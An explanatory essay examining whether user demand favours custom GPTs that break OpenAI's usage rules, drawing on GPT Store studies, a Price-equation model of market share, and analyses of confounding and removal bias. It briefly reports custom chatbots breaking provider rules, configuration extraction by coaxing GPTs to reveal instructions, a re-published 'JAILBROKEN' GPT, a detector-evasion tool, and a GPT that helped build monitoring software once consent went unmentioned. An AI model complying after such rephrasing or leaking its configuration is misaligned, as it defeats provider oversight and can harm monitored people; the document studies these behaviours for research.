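# Whether user demand selects for AI products that break their provider's rules

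## AI products, the rules set for them and the marketplaces that list them

Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train large AI models and let other people build products on them, from homework tutors to chatbots that play a lover. The companies publish rules about what those products may do. Many products break the rules, and some of them draw large audiences. Their popularity alone does not show whether breaking the rules leads people to use a product more, rate it higher or find it nearer the top of a list.

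Much of the public evidence comes from the GPT Store, which OpenAI opened inside ChatGPT on January 10, 2024. The store lists custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that somebody has set up for a particular purpose. In *Introducing the GPT Store*, OpenAI counted more than three million of them two months after it first let users make them. OpenAI banned girlfriend chatbots from the store the day it opened, but a search for "girlfriend" the next day brought up at least eight, according to a Quartz report that xtimes reposted in *Romancing the Code*. One of them, Virtual Sweetheart, offered visitors ready-made opening lines such as "What does your dream girl look like?"

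### Provider, builder, marketplace, user

Four parties were involved in Virtual Sweetheart. OpenAI, the provider, trained the model that generates its text. A builder, who needed no programming skills, told the model how to behave. A marketplace listed the product and ranked it among others. A user searched for "girlfriend" and picked one of the results.

OpenAI is both the provider and the marketplace in the GPT Store. Elsewhere, different companies often fill these roles. For example, a companion app on a phone may run on one firm's model while Apple or Google runs the store that lists it. Even custom GPTs are listed outside the GPT Store. *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (Su, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) lists eight independent sites that catalogued them in March 2024, the largest with about 798,000 entries. These sites can order and promote custom GPTs as they like, but only OpenAI or the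 builder can remove one entirely, because the chatbots still run inside ChatGPT.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make the builder of a custom GPT solely responsible for its configuration and any output based on it, and allow OpenAI to remove any custom GPT at any time, for any reason and without notice. According to OpenAI's help page *GPTs in ChatGPT*, builders cannot view the conversations people have with their GPTs, so the public chat count and rating are among the few signs they have of what users want.

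### What a configuration contains

A configuration is the set of instructions, files, tools and settings that turns the provider's model into a particular product without retraining it. *Towards Safer Chatbots* (Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues, 2025), which tested 782 custom GPTs against OpenAI's rules, describes its main parts. The instructions, written in ordinary language, set the chatbot's role and limits, and ChatGPT places them before everything the user types. Knowledge files are documents the model can consult while it answers. Actions connect the chatbot to outside services through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. The builder can also write opening lines for users to click and switch on OpenAI's own tools, such as web search and image generation.

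A builder can make a girlfriend chatbot almost entirely through its instructions. The builder might write that the model is a 26-year-old named Mia who adores the user, upload a page of invented childhood memories, and turn on image generation for selfies. When a user types "good evening", the model receives the instructions first and then the greeting. It either answers directly or calls a tool and uses the result to write its answer. In *GPTRACKER*, an eight-month survey of the GPT Store, Shen, Shen and colleagues recorded thousands of exchanges at this level of detail and found that about four in five of the rule-breaking GPTs they ran used no tools. A builder cannot add saved memory. Each conversation with a custom GPT starts afresh, so Mia would have no record of earlier conversations, even with someone who had been using the chatbot for three months.

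Outsiders cannot read a GPT's instructions. Shen and colleagues found that the store's data include a field for them, but it is empty for every account except the builder's. OpenAI confirms in *Sharing and publishing GPTs* that builders who publish in the store cannot give other people permission to view a GPT's configuration. Outsiders can see the name, description, category, opening lines and list of tools. With some digging, they can also find the types of the uploaded files and the settings of any connection to an outside service.

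Researchers have worked around this in two ways. Shen and colleagues went by what a builder openly offers: they had a language model score each GPT's name, description and opening lines for signs of forbidden use, and two of them then checked the suspects by hand. That catches a chatbot whose opening line asks about the user's dream girl. It misses one that bills itself as a study partner and turns amorous in the third message. To catch that one, somebody has to talk to it, and Rodriguez and colleagues did so by machine, putting five direct requests to each GPT and having a language model judge the answers. They count a GPT *G* as complying with a rule *P* only if every answer complies:

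C(G, P) = c(G, P, q₁) ∧ c(G, P, q₂) ∧ … ∧ c(G, P, qₙ)

Here each *q* is a test request, *c* is 1 if the answer keeps the rule and 0 otherwise, and ∧ means "and". A chatbot fails if any of its answers breaks the rule. The test therefore shows whether a chatbot can break the rule when asked, but not how often it does so in ordinary use. A pass holds only for the requests tried, and adding requests can raise the number of failures but not lower it.

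Answers are also harder to judge than this suggests. When three of the researchers separately labelled the same 30 exchanges, they agreed well on plain requests, scoring 0.826 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is what chance would give. On requests framed as fiction or role-play, the score fell to 0.126, and the researchers dropped such requests from the main study. This is a particular problem for judging girlfriend chatbots, which work entirely through role-play.

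A tester also cannot tell from a bad answer alone what caused it. The cause may be the builder's instructions, an uploaded file or the provider's model, which might have given the same answer with no configuration. To tell these apart, the tester has to put the same request to the base model, meaning the model before any builder has configured it.

### Rules from three places

The provider's usage policy sets out what its models may be used for, wherever they run. A marketplace adds its own conditions for the products it lists. The law applies regardless of both. A product can comply with one of these sets of rules while breaking another.

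OpenAI rewrote its usage policy on the day the store opened. *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs* (Bai, 2024) reports that the new policy had three lists: prohibitions for everyone, further prohibitions for people who build on OpenAI's models, and restrictions on what could appear in the GPT Store. The store list barred profanity in a GPT's name, for instance. It also contained the rule that Virtual Sweetheart broke, which the Indian news site BOOM quoted at the time: "We don't allow GPTs dedicated to fostering romantic companionship or performing regulated activities."

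OpenAI's rule against GPTs dedicated to romance was one of its conditions for listing, although it appeared in the usage policy. A developer who built a girlfriend app on the same model through the API and sold it elsewhere did not break the rule. The word "dedicated" narrowed it further, to GPTs whose purpose was romance. Rodriguez and colleagues needed criteria that a machine could apply to single answers, so they wrote broader ones. Under these, a GPT also fails if it joins in romantic role-play or keeps up affectionate language that casts it as a partner. A storytelling GPT that plays a love scene on request might therefore fail their test even though it isn't dedicated to romance.

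OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, 2026, no longer mention romantic companionship, which an earlier version banned. OpenAI had replaced its separate lists of rules for each service with one universal set in October 2025. The policies still forbid academic dishonesty, so a GPT that ghostwrites essays breaks the rules now as it did in 2024, but no rule specifically bans an adult girlfriend chatbot anymore. Counts of rule-breaking in the GPT Store therefore depend heavily on which version of the policy the researchers applied.

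The listing conditions have also changed. OpenAI is replacing custom GPTs with plugins, which bundle instructions, files and connected apps and have their own directory. It will retire custom GPTs for most of its Enterprise customers on December 11, 2026. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* require a plugin to comply with the usage policy and to be suitable for users aged 13 to 17. An explicit girlfriend plugin for adults could therefore comply with the usage policy and still not qualify for the directory.

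A girlfriend chatbot that starts to treat its user's depression could break the law as well as OpenAI's policy. The law firm Baker Donelson reports that Illinois prohibits therapy through AI unless a licensed professional delivers it, and that Nevada and Utah have banned or strictly regulated the practice. OpenAI's policy also forbids tools that give other people tailored advice that requires a licence, unless a licensed professional is suitably involved. OpenAI calls its rules "no substitute for legal requirements", and they also prohibit some lawful uses of its models, such as political campaigning.

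A product is rule-breaking if it does something forbidden by the usage policy that applies to it, or if its builder offers it as doing so. Many such products are legal. A companion app that flirts under a policy that permits flirting breaks no rule, even if a stricter provider would object. It is a less-restricted product, meaning one that refuses less than its rivals do.

### What the store counts and what it shows

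Engagement means measured use, such as chats opened, minutes spent or days on which a user comes back. The GPT Store publishes only the number of chats. Su and colleagues found this figure in the store's data under the heading "vanity_metrics", and Shen and colleagues note that the public sees it rounded, as in "6K+". Someone who opens Virtual Sweetheart out of curiosity, meets a refusal and leaves adds one chat to the total, as does someone who stays all night. The total also doesn't show whether the chats came from a thousand visitors or fifty regulars. Because it is cumulative, it favours older GPTs. Builders can edit a GPT after publication, so most of its chats may belong to an earlier version that behaved differently. Use is also very uneven. Most of the GPTs that Rodriguez and colleagues tested had fewer than 1,000 chats, while a few had more than 100,000, so an average over such a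 group mainly reflects its most used GPTs.

As of March 2024, Su and colleagues found that the store displayed no user ratings or reviews, unlike the mobile app stores. Ratings were added later. Shen and colleagues, who collected data until October of that year, describe a five-step scale from "bad" to "excellent", with the average shown on each GPT's page. That average includes only users who chose to rate, and about two-thirds of the rule-breaking GPTs in the survey had no reviews. Most ratings in the sample that Rodriguez and colleagues drew were between 4.0 and 4.5. A low score is also ambiguous, because one user may have marked Virtual Sweetheart down for refusing sexual conversation and another for engaging in it.

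A GPT's position in the store also affects how much it is used. OpenAI launched the store with a leaderboard of popular and trending GPTs in categories such as writing and education, alongside a selection of featured GPTs that included a hiking guide from AllTrails and a coding tutor from Khan Academy. OpenAI's staff chose the featured GPTs, so being featured is not a measure of demand. Leaderboard rank does depend on use, but it also brings more use, so a high rank is partly self-reinforcing. Few GPTs get either kind of placement. Shen and colleagues found about 200 GPTs on the store's homepage at a time when their searches had turned up 755,297. Users had to find the rest, including Virtual Sweetheart, by searching or following a link.

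OpenAI intended to reward builders for some of these figures. At the launch, it announced that it would pay builders in the United States according to user engagement with their GPTs, and its plugin guidelines now offer the possibility of better placement for plugins with high user satisfaction. A GPT's public page doesn't show how often the chatbot breaks a rule or how often users have reported it.

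### How the question arose

The worry is older than the GPT Store. Mobile app stores rank apps partly by downloads and ratings, and social media feeds rank posts partly by how much attention they are likely to hold. Critics had long argued that both systems promote whatever people find hard to resist, including material that the companies' own rules forbid.

The Decoder, a technology news site, said users took only two days to break the GPT Store's new rules, and named "Virtual Sweetheart" and "Korean Girlfriend" as examples. Futurism found more by searching for "girlfriend", "romantic" and "horny". OpenAI responded, "We remove GPTs that violate our policies as we see them." Nine months after the launch, Gizmodo still found more than 100 GPTs that appeared to break the rules on cheating, gambling, medical advice, romance and sex.

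Those first two days are weak evidence about demand, though. Futurism noticed that some of the banned chatbots seemed to be older than the store itself, which is plausible because builders had been able to make custom GPTs since November 2023. The leaderboard cannot have prompted the creation of chatbots that existed before it. Their presence in the first week shows that builders were ready to offer girlfriend chatbots, perhaps because they expected an audience. Only later data could show whether users then favoured those chatbots over the ones that kept the rules.

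## What it would mean for demand to select for rule-breaking

Demand selecting for rule-breaking would mean that rule-breaking products make up a growing share of the market, and that their share grows because people use them more, keep them longer or copy them more often than other products. Virtual Sweetheart's popularity alone wouldn't show this. The claim could be false in several ways, and testing each requires different evidence.

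### Breaking a rule, refusing less and doing harm

An AI product can break its provider's rules, refuse less than its rivals do, or cause harm without doing the other two. People easily confuse the three, which often occur together. For example, a GPT that writes convincing phishing emails breaks OpenAI's policy, answers a request that most chatbots refuse, and helps somebody steal.

Rodriguez and colleagues found something close to pure rule-breaking in one of the most widely used GPTs they tested. Its builder advertised it for querying and summarising documents, but it wrote a complete university-level essay when they asked for one, which broke the rule against academic dishonesty as they applied it. Plain ChatGPT tends to write such essays too, so the GPT was no less restricted than its rivals. The essay would also have harmed nobody if a teacher had wanted it as an example for class.

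A fiction app whose provider's usage policy allows violence in stories might write a murder scene that its competitors decline. It is less restricted than they are, but it breaks no rule and hurts no one. A mushroom-guide app might cause harm by telling a forager that a death cap is safe to eat, even though it refuses exactly what every other chatbot refuses and keeps to its provider's policy.

Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish compliance with a provider's rules from safety, which concerns harmful or illegal output, and from alignment, which concerns human values more broadly. They do so because the rules partly reflect the provider's own choices. A ban on romance or ghostwriting, they note, comes from a platform's decisions and from institutional norms. If people prefer chatbots that refuse less, that is evidence of demand for rule-breaking only where the policy forbids the request. A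 chatbot can also harm its users without breaking any rule.

### Deciding which products count

Measuring a share requires sorting products into those that break the rules and those that comply. The behavioural definition that Rodriguez and colleagues use counts a GPT as a rule-breaker if even one of its answers to their five test requests breaks the rule. If a GPT breaks the rule in 5% of its answers to such requests, and its answers are independent, it has a 23% chance of being counted as a rule-breaker. If it breaks the rule in 20% of them, the chance is 67%.

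That strictness makes demand harder to study. It groups a tutor that broke the rule once with a ghostwriter that wrote all five essays, although a student looking for essays would soon notice the difference. If students strongly preferred the ghostwriters, combining the two would dilute the effect, and a study might miss it. Recording how many of the five answers broke the rule would preserve the distinction.

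Shen and colleagues, who judged GPTs by what their builders openly offer, identified 2,051 as misused, about 0.3% of those they had collected. Rodriguez and colleagues judged 58.7% of theirs non-compliant. Much of that gap comes from the samples, because Rodriguez's team searched for words such as "girlfriend", "hacker" and "homework". The teams also checked different rules. But even for a single product, the two definitions can give different results. A GPT that promises finished essays and then refuses to write them breaks the rules if judged by its offer, but not if judged by its behaviour. The offer probably matters more for whether a student opens the GPT, and the behaviour for whether the student comes back.

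### The argument in five premises

The argument that demand favours rule-breaking is structured much like Darwin's argument about species. In *The Units of Selection*, Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals in a population differ, different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents' contributions to future generations are correlated with their offspring's.

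*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, extends the idea to AI. It argues that AI systems differ in their algorithms and data, that developers can adapt new systems from old ones, and that accurate, cheap or self-preserving systems are more likely to replace others. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes most such arguments as abstract and reports an experiment that deliberately creates the conditions for selection. Its language-model agents solve arithmetic problems in a small market, which rewards accuracy in one version and using little text in the other.

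Nobody arranged those conditions in the GPT Store, so each of them needs evidence there. The argument takes five premises:

1. Products differ in whether, or how far, they break the rules.
2. Users favour the rule-breakers.
3. Marketplaces turn that favour into exposure.
4. Successful configurations last, and builders copy them.
5. Removal does not outpace all this.

Exposure and removal are both part of what Lewontin calls differential fitness. They are separate premises here because the marketplace controls them.

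Users can only choose between products if the products differ. A researcher could refute the premise that they do by putting the same requests to many GPTs with the same purpose and getting the same verdicts from all of them. Differences between a romance chatbot and a coding assistant would not support the premise, since few people looking for one would settle for the other.

The claim that users favour rule-breaking products would be wrong if people opened, rated and returned to compliant products at least as much as rule-breaking ones of similar purpose, quality and age. The best test would randomly assign people to one of two versions of a chatbot that differ only in whether they break the rule. Public chat counts are a poor substitute, partly because some chats may not come from people. Su and colleagues saw chat counts grow so abnormally fast that they suspected automated scripts or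 botnets (networks of remotely controlled computers) of pushing a GPT up the rankings.

Marketplaces would not bring more users to the chatbots people favour if rank did not depend on use or ratings, if rule-breakers were kept off the lists however popular they were, or if a higher rank brought no extra use. Evidence for any of these would weaken the argument that demand selects for rule-breaking but not refute it, because chatbots can also spread through links and word of mouth.

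Copying is hard to establish because it requires showing that builders copy successful products more than unsuccessful ones, and that the copies also break the rules. Builders do have the opportunity to copy, since many fail to protect their instructions from users who coax the chatbot into revealing them. In *A First Look at GPT Apps*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) followed three GPT stores over ten months and tried to extract the configurations of the 10,000 most popular GPTs. They could easily access nearly 90% of the instructions, and they found considerable plagiarism and duplication.

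But duplication alone doesn't show that builders are copying successful products. Shen and colleagues traced 97 GPTs, all meant to help users get AI-written text past detectors, to a single builder who made them within four hours on January 11, 2024, the day after the store opened. That builder was probably anticipating demand rather than copying GPTs that had already succeeded there. Evidence that builders copy without regard to success, or that popular configurations disappear as fast as unpopular ones, would refute the premise.

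Rule-breaking may fail to spread even if users favour rule-breakers and copies generally resemble their originals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* credits the philosopher Samir Okasha with the point that the parents with the most offspring may be the ones whose offspring resemble them least. Suppose that builders copy the most popular girlfriend chatbots but tone them down to avoid removal, and faithfully copy only the obscure explicit ones. On average, rule-breakers would still be more popular and copies would still resemble their originals, but the popular chatbots would pass on little of their rule-breaking. A study therefore has to follow particular products and their copies, rather than measure popularity in one sample and copying in another.

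The premise about removal depends on the removal rate, the share of rule-breaking products that the marketplace takes down in a given period. Shen and colleagues estimated when GPTs disappeared by crawling the store every two weeks and recording the date of the first crawl in which a GPT was missing. They reported 1,804 GPTs to OpenAI on September 11, 2024, and 1,316 of them (73%) were gone by September 25. But those removals followed one large report from outside, and the team saw no comparable spike at any other time. A removal rate also overstates the effect of removal if products come back. The same team found five builders who had made a new version of a removed GPT. One replaced "Vortex GPT [JAILBROKEN]" with "Vortex GPT" within days.

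### How a share rises or falls

How fast removal has to be is a matter of arithmetic. Let *p* be the rule-breakers' share of all use. Let *wb* be their growth factor, meaning this month's use divided by last month's, so that 20% growth gives 1.2. Let *wc* be the growth factor of the compliers, and *w* the average of the two, weighted by share. The change in the rule-breakers' share over the month is then

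Δp = p(1 − p)(wb − wc) / w

The formula is a special case of the Price equation. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, writes the change in any type's share as its current share times (its growth factor / the average growth factor − 1). For rule-breakers that is p(wb/w − 1), or p(wb − w)/w. Since *w* equals p·wb + (1 − p)·wc, the gap between *wb* and *w* is (1 − p)(wb − wc), and substituting it gives the formula above.

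Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, explains why the result takes this form. Selection equals the variance of a trait multiplied by the slope of the line that relates the trait to growth. For a yes-or-no trait, the variance is p(1 − p), and the slope here is (wb − wc)/w. Demand therefore raises the rule-breakers' share only if products differ, which makes the variance positive, and rule-breakers grow faster than compliers, which makes the slope positive. The equation also applies outside genetics. *Studying Language Change Using Price Equation and Pólya-urn Dynamics* applies it to language and notes that it covers learning and culture too.

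Suppose rule-breaking products have 10% of use and grow 20% a month, while compliant products grow 10%. Out of every 1,000 chats, the rule-breakers' 100 become 120 and the others' 900 become 990, so the rule-breakers' share rises to 10.8% (120 of 1,110). If the marketplace also removes 15% of the rule-breaking products during the month, and their use disappears with them, the 120 falls to 102 and the share is 9.3% (102 of 1,092).

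At the break-even removal rate *r*, rule-breakers grow as fast after removals as compliers do: wb(1 − *r*) = wc, so *r* = 1 − wc/wb. In the example, this is 1 − 1.1/1.2, or 8.3% a month. Small differences in monthly growth add up if the rates hold for a year.

| Monthly removal rate | Rule-breakers' growth after removal | Share after one month | Share after twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 10.8% | 24.0% |
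| 8.3% | 10% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 15% | 2% | 9.3% | 4.3% |

With 15% removal, rule-breakers' share of use falls even though their total use still grows by 2% a month. A journalist who tracked only the rule-breakers' chat counts could truthfully report record use.

The break-even rate doesn't depend on how common rule-breakers are, but the speed of change does. Their share changes fastest when they have half the market, because p(1 − p) is largest there. If they had only 0.3% of use, the same growth advantage would add less than 0.03 percentage points to their share in the first month, which would be very hard to detect.

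The example also assumes that removed products have average use and that their users don't switch to other products. Removing 15% of rule-breaking listings might remove only 2% of the use if the marketplace mostly catches obscure ones. If half of the displaced use moved to the surviving rule-breakers, they would have 111 chats instead of 102, and their share would rise slightly to 10.1%, even though the 15% removal rate is well above 8.3%.

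The Price equation is true by definition, so it cannot predict anything without further assumptions. Gardner values it because it defines selection, though critics find it uninformative. In a marketplace, the growth factors have to be measured repeatedly because they can change. Rule-breakers might grow quickly while they are rare, then stall once they have reached the minority who want them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes similar cases in biology, where each type spreads when it is rarer and the mix settles at a stable level. So the rule-breakers' share could be flat even though some users strongly prefer them.

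There is also some reason to expect market selection to be weak. *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth* (Dosi, Moschella and colleagues, 2013) compared firms in the United States and Europe and found only a weak relationship between a firm's productivity and its growth. Firms' own learning mattered more than the market's shift towards the more productive ones. AI products differ from these firms in many ways, especially because users can switch chatbots in seconds, but the finding is still a reason not to assume that whatever users like will quickly take over.

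A builder editing an existing chatbot is the equivalent of a firm's own learning. If every builder loosened their chatbot's instructions in the same week, rule-breaking would become more common even if no product grew faster than another. The full Price equation has a second term for such changes, which Frank describes as covering everything beyond selection. Demand might well have prompted the edits, but it would have worked through the builders' decisions, not through the growth of products that already broke the rules.

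### Hard cases

A custom chatbot may break a rule only because its base model does. Rodriguez and colleagues tested this by sending each set of requests to ChatGPT without any configuration, which they were able to do for 688 of the GPTs. Of those GPTs, 382 had failed, and GPT-4 on its own failed 362 of the same sets. The results matched in 93% of cases. Only 34 GPTs failed where GPT-4 passed, and 14 passed where GPT-4 failed.

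The researchers wrote requests to fit each GPT's description, so they tested the base model on a different set for each GPT. The base model failed about half of these requests with no builder involved. Most of the apparent difference between custom GPTs therefore came from what the researchers asked. An essay-writing GPT still counts as a rule-breaker under the behavioural definition, but its willingness to write essays gives it no advantage over other GPTs on the same model or over ChatGPT itself. Demand could still reward rule-breaking by drawing users from one provider's model to another's.

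The romance chatbots were a partial exception. Several took on explicit romantic personas or promoted outside services with similar chatbots. The base models did neither, so the builders of these chatbots had added something that users could prefer or avoid.

Suppose next that rule-breakers reach 10.8% of use and the provider then lifts the rule. Their share drops to zero, although every chatbot behaves as before and no user has switched. The fall belongs in the Price equation's second term because it comes from reclassification rather than differences in growth. OpenAI made this kind of change when it removed its ban on romantic companionship. A study can avoid the problem by judging all products against one dated version of the policy for the whole period. It would then measure whether demand favours what the old rule forbade, which is slightly different from whether demand favours breaking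 the current rules.

Users may also like a product despite its violations. Elliott Sober illustrates this kind of difference with a toy example in a paper on natural selection, *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (2008). A batch contains round marbles, all of them red, and square marbles of other colours. A filter with round holes lets only the round, red ones through. There is selection *of* red marbles, because they get through more often, but selection *for* roundness, because being round is what gets them through.

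A homework GPT might explain algebra unusually well and also write students' essays. If students come for the algebra, essay-writing spreads as redness does in Sober's filter. Its share rises because students use the products that have it, so there is selection of rule-breaking. But demand does not select *for* it, and the builder could have the chatbot refuse essays without losing many students. If students come for the essays, a refusal will send them elsewhere. Popularity figures look the same in both cases. Telling them apart requires changing the trait while keeping everything else the same, as one could by dropping a round green marble into the filter. Here, that would mean offering a tutor that explains algebra just as well but refuses to write essays.

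Demand can favour a violation even when users don't know that it breaks a rule. A student may have no idea that OpenAI forbids ghostwriting but still choose a GPT because it ghostwrites. Demand cannot favour conduct that users don't see in the same way. *Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps* (Carrillo, Martin-Navarro and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,286 custom GPTs and the data they pass to outside services. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, that study showed that many GPTs connect to services that collect extensive personal data, very often without proper disclosure in their privacy policies. Shen and colleagues also found 446 GPTs displaying malicious web domains, some of them posing as legitimate trading platforms.

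People can't prefer a chatbot for leaking their data if they don't know that it does. Hidden violations may spread anyway, for example if a builder earns money from the data and spends it on advertising. The product could then become popular without users wanting what the rule forbids, because the reward for breaking the rule would come from whoever pays for the data.

### False signs of selection

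Even a clear gap in growth between rule-breakers and compliers doesn't show that rule-breaking caused it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when variants reproduce at different rates, the difference between them may not be the cause, and the same thing may not happen again. Chance alone can produce a gap, particularly in a store where a handful of GPTs get most of the chats. Three other sources of error are more systematic.

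Confounding by category can make users seem to prefer rule-breaking when they are choosing only by topic. In the sample of Rodriguez and colleagues, 98.0% of romance GPTs broke the rules, against 7.4% of cybersecurity GPTs. Suppose there are 100 of each, with 98 and 7 rule-breakers, and every romance GPT gets 1,000 chats and every cybersecurity GPT gets 200, whether or not it breaks a rule. Rule-breakers would average 947 chats and the rest 217, a roughly fourfold difference due entirely to topic. If the cybersecurity GPTs were the popular ones, the same confounding would make rule-breaking look unpopular.

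The usual remedy is to compare products within a category. This hardly works for romance, the category where users may want rule-breaking most, because only two of the 100 GPTs follow the rules, and any peculiarities of those two would determine the result.

A product can also become popular before it starts breaking rules. A homework tutor might follow the rules for its first 100,000 chats, until repeated requests for finished essays lead its builder to edit the instructions to allow them. A researcher who tests it the following week would find a popular product that breaks the rules, even though it gained nearly all its users while following them. Popularity could also make a builder more careful, since the builder of a popular GPT has more to lose if it is removed. Comparing a product's current behaviour with its total past chats doesn't show which came first. Researchers can guard against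 this by recording how each product behaves and then measuring how its use grows.

The last error comes from looking only at products the marketplace hasn't removed. Imagine 100 rule-breaking products, half with 50 chats each and half with 1,000, and a group of compliant products with the same spread. Both groups average 525 chats. If the marketplace removes 40 of the little-used rule-breakers, perhaps because it catches many of them soon after publication, the remaining 60 average 842. They now look much more popular than the compliant products, although no user's behaviour has changed. If user reports drive removal instead, the marketplace may remove 40 of the heavily used ones, and the average falls to 208. Without knowing which products the marketplace removed, nobody can tell how far the remaining products' popularity reflects demand, or whether removal has raised or lowered their average.

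Repeated crawls help a great deal because they preserve the chat counts of products that later disappear, but they miss any GPT that OpenAI removes before the first crawl after its publication. Shen and colleagues made their first crawl on March 26, 2024, almost eleven weeks after the store opened, so their data also lack the girlfriend chatbots that OpenAI took down in the first weeks.

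## Popularity and ratings of rule-breaking custom GPTs

Research on the GPT Store from 2024 and early 2025 gives little sign that users prefer rule-breaking GPTs. Among GPTs whose answers researchers tested against OpenAI's rules, the compliant ones seem to have had slightly more chats. GPTs that openly offered something forbidden had fewer reviews and lower ratings than the rest of the store. A January 2026 study of medical GPTs, however, suggests that users do prefer rule-breaking ones. All this evidence is fairly weak, because the GPTs differ in many ways besides whether they break a rule.

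### Chats and compliance

To find GPTs to test, Rodriguez and colleagues used fifteen search words, five each for romance, cybersecurity and academic work. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote the test requests and judged the answers. One of the researchers labelled 40 exchanges by hand, and GPT-4o's judgments matched those labels on 39.

Of the 782 GPTs, 459 broke a rule at least once, including nearly all of the romance GPTs, about two-thirds of the academic ones and few of the cybersecurity ones. Some of the violations are milder than these totals suggest. For example, one cybersecurity GPT helped to build a monitoring tool for network administration. It refused the same job when told that the people monitored hadn't consented, and complied again when the request didn't mention consent.

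The team then ran four statistical tests to see whether the 323 compliant GPTs and the 459 rule-breaking ones differed in their number of chats. Each test's p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two groups were alike.

| Test | What it looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mann–Whitney U | Whether one group tends to rank above the other in chats | A difference (p = 0.0168), with a small effect size (r = 0.085) |
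| Kendall's rank correlation | Whether compliance goes with a higher rank in chats | A very weak positive correlation (τ = 0.072, p = 0.0167) |
| Logistic regression | Whether the number of chats predicts compliance | No effect detected (p = 0.2580) |
| Point-biserial correlation | Whether compliance and the number of chats have a linear relationship | No correlation detected (p = 0.2329) |

The four tests amount to roughly two. Mann–Whitney and Kendall both use only how the GPTs rank by number of chats. When one of the variables is yes or no, they are almost the same calculation, which is why their p-values are nearly equal. The other two tests use the raw number of chats, so it isn't surprising that they detected nothing, since a few GPTs with more than 100,000 chats can outweigh several hundred with fewer than 1,000.

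Rodriguez and colleagues don't say which group had more chats. But their formal definition gives compliance the value 1, and they describe the correlation between compliance and chats as positive. If they coded the tests the same way, compliant GPTs tended to have slightly more chats. With groups of this size, an r of 0.085 means that a random compliant GPT would have more chats than a random rule-breaking one about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference between the groups.

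Sample size is not the main problem in interpreting a null or tiny result here, because a rank test on 782 GPTs would detect a correlation of 0.1 about four times in five. A strong link between rule-breaking and popularity across the whole sample is therefore unlikely, but this does not rule out a strong link within one of the topics.

### Why pooling the topics can mislead

The team pooled all three topics in its tests, so differences between topics could confound the results. Pooling can create a false preference, hide a real one, or reverse it. The table below uses invented chat counts and the study's violation rates, with 100 GPTs in each topic. In this example, rule-breakers get 50% more chats than compliant GPTs within every topic.

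| Topic | Rule-breakers | Chats per rule-breaker | Compliant GPTs | Chats per compliant GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | 98 | 150 | 2 | 100 |
| Academic | 67 | 300 | 33 | 200 |
| Cybersecurity | 7 | 1,500 | 93 | 1,000 |
| All three | 172 | 263 | 128 | 780 |

In the bottom row, compliant GPTs look three times as popular as rule-breaking ones because most compliant GPTs belong to the busiest topic. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox. Rodriguez and colleagues don't report chats by topic, so readers can't tell in which direction pooling the topics skewed their result.

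Academic GPTs would allow the best comparison within a topic, since about a third of them complied. Many serve similar purposes and students can easily switch between them, so a test on that group alone would be better evidence about demand than the pooled result.

### Violations that any GPT would commit

Even among academic GPTs, most of the rule-breakers probably had little to distinguish them. The base model GPT-4 also failed the requests that 348 of the 382 rule-breaking GPTs (91%) had failed, and the count was the same for GPT-4o. If one of these GPTs has 100,000 chats and another has 50, the gap probably comes from something other than rule-breaking, such as a better name, an earlier launch or a link that spread on social media.

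Configuration made some difference. Only the custom GPT failed in 34 cases, and only GPT-4 failed in 14. If random variation in the answers alone caused these disagreements, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. Builders therefore loosened the model slightly overall, though some of the 34 cases are probably due to chance.

The popularity of those 34 GPTs would bear most directly on the question, because they did something that the base model refused to do. Rodriguez and colleagues don't report how many chats those GPTs had. The group would also be too small for a reliable comparison, because a single very popular GPT could determine the average.

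In the romance category, plain GPT-4 and a custom GPT can also both fail the test while differing in ways users care about. GPT-4 can fail with one affectionate reply, while a custom GPT fails by playing a devoted girlfriend in every answer. The finding that most violations came from the base model is therefore more informative about essays, where the two products are close substitutes, than about romance.

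### GPTs that advertise what the rules forbid

Shen and colleagues searched the store with the 10,000 most common English words, looking for GPTs that openly offered a forbidden service. They classed 2,051 GPTs as misused, in categories such as illegal activity, fraud and pornography. These GPTs had an average of 361 chats each.

The misused GPTs appear to have been used less than half as much as the average GPT in the store. Su and colleagues collected 722,349 GPTs in January 2025, and the totals in the 2025 version of their study work out to about 768 chats for each GPT that had a category.

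The dates make this comparison unreliable, because Shen's team finished collecting data in October 2024 and chat counts were rising quickly. Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem*, took a random sample from a list compiled in March 2024 and updated its figures in February 2025. The average rose from about 150 chats per GPT to about 1,200. At that rate, three months could account for much of the gap. OpenAI also removed many of the misused GPTs in September, so they stopped gaining chats.

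Averages are a poor guide here in any case, because one product accounted for some 40% of the chats. The most used of the 2,051 misused GPTs, a tool for rewriting AI-generated text so that detectors wouldn't recognise it, had 300,000 chats and ranked 18th in the world in the store's Writing category. All the misused GPTs together had about 740,000 chats (2,051 × 361). Without this tool, the average falls from 361 to about 215.

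The detector-evasion tool has a larger effect on the average for its own category. Shen and colleagues list 544 fraud GPTs with an average of 578 chats each, or about 314,000 in total. The tool is almost certainly one of them, since "undetectable" and "bypass" are among the category's most typical words. If so, it had about 95% of the category's chats, and the other 543 GPTs averaged 27 each.

It may also explain an inconsistency in the paper. In the text, Shen and colleagues name pornography as the most used category, with an average of 521 chats, but in their table fraud is higher, at 578. Leaving out the tool would put pornography first, but they don't say they did so, and the discrepancy may just be a mistake.

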